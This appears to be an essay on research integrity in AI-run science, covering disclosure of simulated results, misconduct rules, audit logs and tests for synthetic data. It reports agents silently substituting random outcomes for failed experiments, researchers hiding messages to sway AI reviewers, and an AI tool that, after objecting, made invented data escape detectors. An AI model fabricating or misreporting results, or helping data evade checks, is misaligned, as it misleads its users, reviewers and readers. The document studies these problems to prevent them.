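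An accurate version would be: "The new method answered 116 of 200 test items correctly (58%) and the baseline answered 104 (52%). We have no result for the rival method, because its service timed out on all 200 calls."

This version leaves out the 49% because random outcomes contain no information about the rival method. If a simulated arm does belong in a paper, the sentence reporting it should state what generated the values and what they represent, as in "A simulated guesser, with a 50% chance of being right on each item, scored 49%."

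The disclosure has to appear in several places, since people quote abstracts, copy tables and download data files without reading the rest.

| Place | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Any simulated result behind a main claim, and any missing comparison that readers would expect | "We could not evaluate the rival method." |
| Methods | The plan, the failure and what replaced the failed step | "All 200 calls timed out. We excluded the random outcomes that our script stored instead." |
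| Table | The status of each arm, in its own row | "Rival method: not run (service unavailable)" |
| Figure | The origin of every simulated line or bar, in the legend | "Dashed line: expected score of random guessing" |
| Data file | The evidence label and the reason for it, beside each value | "simulated; TimeoutError on all 200 calls" |

A data file can circulate without the paper that explained it. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026) describes an article by Gibson and colleagues about two large datasets, on stroke and diabetes, from the data-sharing site Kaggle. Researchers have used both widely in peer-reviewed papers to build models that predict disease. Gibson and colleagues could not verify that either dataset was authentic, and found evidence that both were probably simulated or fabricated. Whoever made the files may have had a harmless purpose, such as teaching, but later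 users could not tell from the files where the data came from.

### What funders, journals and conferences require

US funders treat undisclosed substitutes for real results as possible misconduct. The National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026) reminds researchers that "generating data with AI and claiming it was obtained another way" could amount to fabrication or falsification. It asks them to describe in their manuscripts, applications and presentations how they used AI tools, and to cover this in the methods section so that others can reproduce the work. NIH also quotes a National Science Foundation policy notice, under which misconduct includes fabrication that a person commits through AI-based tools.

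The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), the federal office that oversees misconduct cases in health research, issued guidance on generative AI in August 2026. According to ORI, the guidance covers how to disclose AI use in papers and grant applications, and how to prove misconduct with evidence beyond an AI detector's output. *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, a summary by the consulting firm Ankura, adds that disclosure may help a researcher's defence but does not rule out a finding of misconduct. The guidance does not set a standard form of disclosure or specify which AI-generated materials to keep.

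Journal disclosure rules tend to cover the tools authors use. Futurism reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* requires authors to disclose any use of language models, chatbots or image creators when they submit. The three-arm paper could satisfy such a rule with the sentence "An AI pipeline ran the experiments and drafted the text" and still report 49% for the rival method. The rule would not specifically require disclosure of the fallback, because Python's random number generator is not an AI tool. To catch the substitution, a journal would have to ask whether every reported value comes from the procedure the paper describes.

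The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) criticises publishers that ask authors how they used AI. It says these publishers treat all uses alike, although help with prose carries different risks from help with data analysis. They also assume that AI use is a separate event, when AI is increasingly part of everyday research tools.

Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required an AI system as the main author, asked for more detail. Trehan and Chopra, who submitted a paper, had to complete an AI Involvement Checklist describing the human contribution at each stage. They rated their project 95% autonomous rather than fully autonomous because they had chosen the ideas, adjusted prompts during the work and toned down overoptimistic claims. Their paper also passed a code audit and reviews by AI systems and people, and was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions.

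The checklist records who did the work, but this doesn't show whether a result is real, because a person can enter false results and a fully autonomous project can be free of them. The code audit is more relevant to whether results are real, but Trehan and Chopra do not describe what the auditors checked or whether they also had the logs.

None of these rules specifies how to mark a single simulated number in a table. Medical imaging is further along, because DICOM has a flag for synthetic images that programs can read. A journal could do something similar by requiring every results file to include a column labelling the evidence for each value.

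### When the user did not know

An older version of the US regulations for health research, reproduced in the Online Ethics Center's *Federal Policy on Research Misconduct*, defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". The definition excludes honest error. Under the current text in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a finding of misconduct also requires that the conduct depart significantly from accepted practice and that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The institution must prove the allegation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it is more likely true than not.

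A paper can therefore contain a fabricated value without anyone having committed misconduct, because misconduct depends on what the user knew. A user who saw the time-outs and published the 49% anyway acted knowingly, but one who checked the logs of every arm and missed the fallback because of a fault in the logging software probably made an honest error.

It is hard to judge whether a user who read only the finished paper was reckless. In ordinary legal usage, people act recklessly if they ignore a risk they know about. The more widely researchers know that agents substitute data, the harder it becomes to defend a failure to check. Institutions face a similar question when a senior author signs a paper based on a junior colleague's invented data. According to the Federal Register (2024), the proposal for the current rule defined recklessness and honest error. The revised rule applies to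 all institutions from 1 January 2026, according to CITI Program, so there has been little time to apply it to cases about autonomous pipelines.

Even if the institution finds no misconduct, the paper is still wrong, and the authors have to correct or retract it. Ankura notes that conduct outside the federal definition may still break the rules of a funder, university or journal. It may also be unclear who is to blame. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, lists such "responsibility gaps" among the risks of research agents. An institution cannot discipline an agent, the user may not have known about the error, and the developer may have warned users to check everything.

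Misconduct findings are also too rare to police automated research. ORI had released two findings in 2025 with two weeks of the year left, compared with an average of about ten a year, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025). *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* criticises scientists' long-standing reliance on catching fraud after publication, and calls for standards that apply beforehand. This approach is better for pipelines because a gate can stop an unintended substitute, which penalties for intentional misconduct cannot deter.

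### Should journals require the logs?

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require and audit the full trace logs and code of AI-run research. Peer review focuses on the finished manuscript, but their automated auditor did little better than chance until it had the logs and code as well. Shah, one of these researchers, repeated the proposal in Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026).

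Developers of the two systems the team tested responded by stressing human oversight. In NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which draws on reporting by *Science*, Agent Laboratory co-developer Samuel Schmidgall called the core findings "worth taking seriously" and said that current systems come with many disclaimers about the need for oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, who worked on The AI Scientist, agreed and said that his team does not advocate publishing the systems' outputs "as is".

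Neither developer is quoted as opposing compulsory logs, and the two positions are compatible. A person who oversees a pipeline needs the log as much as a journal does. Shah said the agents' misbehaviour took "a lot of sleuthing to track down" and could slip past a human author. A disclaimer warns that author of the risk, which could make it harder to claim an honest error later, but it does not help the author find the fallback.

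The main drawbacks of compulsory logs are their size, the risk to confidentiality and the time reviewers need to read them. A reviewer reading 250 words a minute would need 40 hours to read a 600,000-word log. The Scholarly Kitchen argues that editors don't have time for prompt logs and screenshots, and favours holding authors responsible for the outcome instead.

A conference can reduce auditing time by checking only the papers it intends to accept. At two hours per paper, auditing all 254 submissions to Agents4Science would take 508 hours, but auditing the 48 accepted papers would take 96. A program could read the logs first and point reviewers to the failed steps, but it could not replace the reviewers. At the 30% false-alarm rate Luo and colleagues measured, their auditor would flag about 14 of 48 sound papers for each pitfall it looked for.

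Logs can contain patient records, passwords, licensed data or a company's unpublished methods. A journal could let authors keep the log confidential and deposit only its hash at submission. If questions arose, an auditor could inspect the log under a confidentiality agreement. Depositing only the hash would also save storage. Authors would have to remove passwords before calculating the hash.

Some problems would remain even with enough money and time. Luo and colleagues warn that their methods may miss misuse that never appears in a log. They also mention researchers who hid messages in their papers to influence AI reviewers, and a long log has more places to hide such a message. A rule that covers only AI-run research would give authors a reason to conceal that an AI system did the work. Undark reports that Carl, an AI system from the company Autoscience Institute, wrote four submissions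 to a 2025 AI conference, with varying human input. Reviewers accepted three without knowing that Carl had written them, which suggests that concealment can succeed.

Applying the same rule to every computational paper would remove that incentive. Authors would keep the run records for their main results, whether a person or a pipeline ran the experiments, and the journal would audit a random sample. This rule would require less than Luo and colleagues ask for, but editors could apply it without working out which papers came from a pipeline.

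### Dishonest insiders

Protected logs do not stop people who want to deceive. Harvard professor Isaac Kohane argues in *How Culture, Incentives, and AI Challenge Scientific Integrity* that cryptographic records of the whole scientific process would be extremely expensive and offer false comfort. He points out that most breaches of cryptographic systems come from people who bend the rules or manipulate others, not from broken codes. In science, the people with inside access include researchers whose careers depend on a striking result.

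He is right that even an intact hash chain can begin with a false entry. Frolov and Kravchenko make the same objection to storing data in a blockchain, because somebody could alter the measurements before they reach the chain.

The objection is much weaker when the user is honest and the agent is unreliable. In the three-arm project, nobody wants a false score for the rival method, and the user is the first person it misleads. A network record that the agent cannot edit would show the user the 200 time-outs. A dishonest user who controls the whole pipeline could omit or falsify that record, so an outside reader needs stronger evidence than the user does.

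Kohane's preferred remedies are routine replication and better incentives. He considers reputation a poor substitute because it can protect cliques and let misleading claims circulate for years. *NEJM AI*, the journal he writes for, will encourage replication studies and give priority to those that test its own papers. Replication would expose the rival's 49% even if every log were false, provided the service became available again and someone could pay to run the 200 items.

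### What the data alone can show

Some checks need only the published numbers. An accuracy on 200 items must be a multiple of 0.5%, so a paper that reports 49.3% contains an error, an invented number or an undisclosed change in the number of items. The GRIM test, which psychologists use to check reported averages, uses the same arithmetic. An invented percentage with one random decimal would pass one time in five, and three such percentages would all pass less than 1% of the time. With 1,000 items, the check is useless because every percentage with one decimal is possible.

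The rival's 49% passes, because coin tosses also produce a whole number of successes. The outcomes for individual items would reveal more. Suppose all three arms used the same 200 items. If the rival's outcomes were unrelated to the baseline's, the expected number of items that both got right would be

104 × 98 / 200 ≈ 51,

with a 95% range of about 44 to 58. Two working methods usually overlap more than that, because they tend to fail on the same hard items. An overlap of 51 would be a reason to ask for the log, though not proof of a substitute, since the rival might work very differently from the baseline.

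Physical measurements offer more to check. In a June 2026 study, Frolov and Kravchenko made four kinds of plot from their synthetic qubit data, all consistent with a single device. They also imitated data from quantum dots (which confine electrons to a tiny region), quantum point contacts (very narrow electrical channels) and three entangled qubits.

A reader who saw only those plots would have little reason to be suspicious. Frolov and Kravchenko identify weaknesses that a larger set of files could expose.

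| What to examine | Possible sign of synthetic data |
|---|---|
| A long series of measurements on one device | Features that should persist change from file to file |
| The physics | Expected effects are missing, such as transitions to higher energy levels |
| The recorded digits | Rounding or noise differs between columns in ways the instrument would not cause |
| Instrument settings, times and temperatures | The entries conflict with the measurements or with one another |

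Frolov and Kravchenko saw the loss of consistency in their own tests. After repeated changes to a dataset, the tool lost track of what it had done and could not reliably restore an earlier version. They did not run a blind test in which physicists sorted real files from synthetic ones, so their study gives no detection rate for any of these signs.

They favour sharing original data because a paper usually shows only 5 to 10 datasets out of hundreds or thousands, and a forger has to make only those few agree. A real study may run for months and leave thousands of files, totalling hundreds of megabytes to terabytes, with settings and times for each measurement. Each of these small devices also has its own pattern of peaks and dips. Someone who altered one file to suggest a discovery would have to make matching changes in later files, and the contradictions would accumulate.

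### Why these tests weaken

Every test of this kind looks for a property that real data have and synthetic data lack. Once a generator reproduces that property, the test can no longer separate them. Kohane saw this happen with a chart he had invented, which linked researchers' citations to their retractions. An AI program flagged several anomalies in his data. He then asked it for a version that would escape detection, and it objected on ethical grounds but complied. Kohane writes that the detectors found nothing wrong with the new data. Mount Sinai, in its account of the case, makes this claim only for most of the detectors.

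Suppose that 50 of 1,000 datasets are synthetic, and that a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. It flags 40 synthetic datasets and about 48 real ones, so nearly half of its flags are right. If a better generator cuts the detection rate to 20%, the test flags 10 synthetic datasets and the same 48 real ones. Only about 17% of its flags are then right, and it misses 40 synthetic datasets instead of 10. An editor who did not know about the new generator would trust both the flags and the passes too much.

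Frolov and Kravchenko expect a race between generators and detectors. AI companies could add watermarks to synthetic data, but people would probably find ways around them. Small alterations to real data are especially hard to detect because nearly all of the file is authentic.

The advantage of sharing original data may also shrink, because it comes partly from the limits of the tool that Frolov and Kravchenko tested, which could not hold gigabytes of data in its working memory. They found that the models had improved considerably between 2023 and 2026 and expect further progress. A coding agent that keeps its work in files may already be more consistent, but they did not test one.

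Shared files can stay useful for longer than any single test, because readers can apply new tests to them for years, and a forger cannot improve a published dataset without leaving a second version. For a computational experiment, the original data should include the raw output behind each score, which in the three-arm project would be the text of the rival's 200 answers. The fallback stored only whether each answer was right or wrong, so the team would have no text to share.
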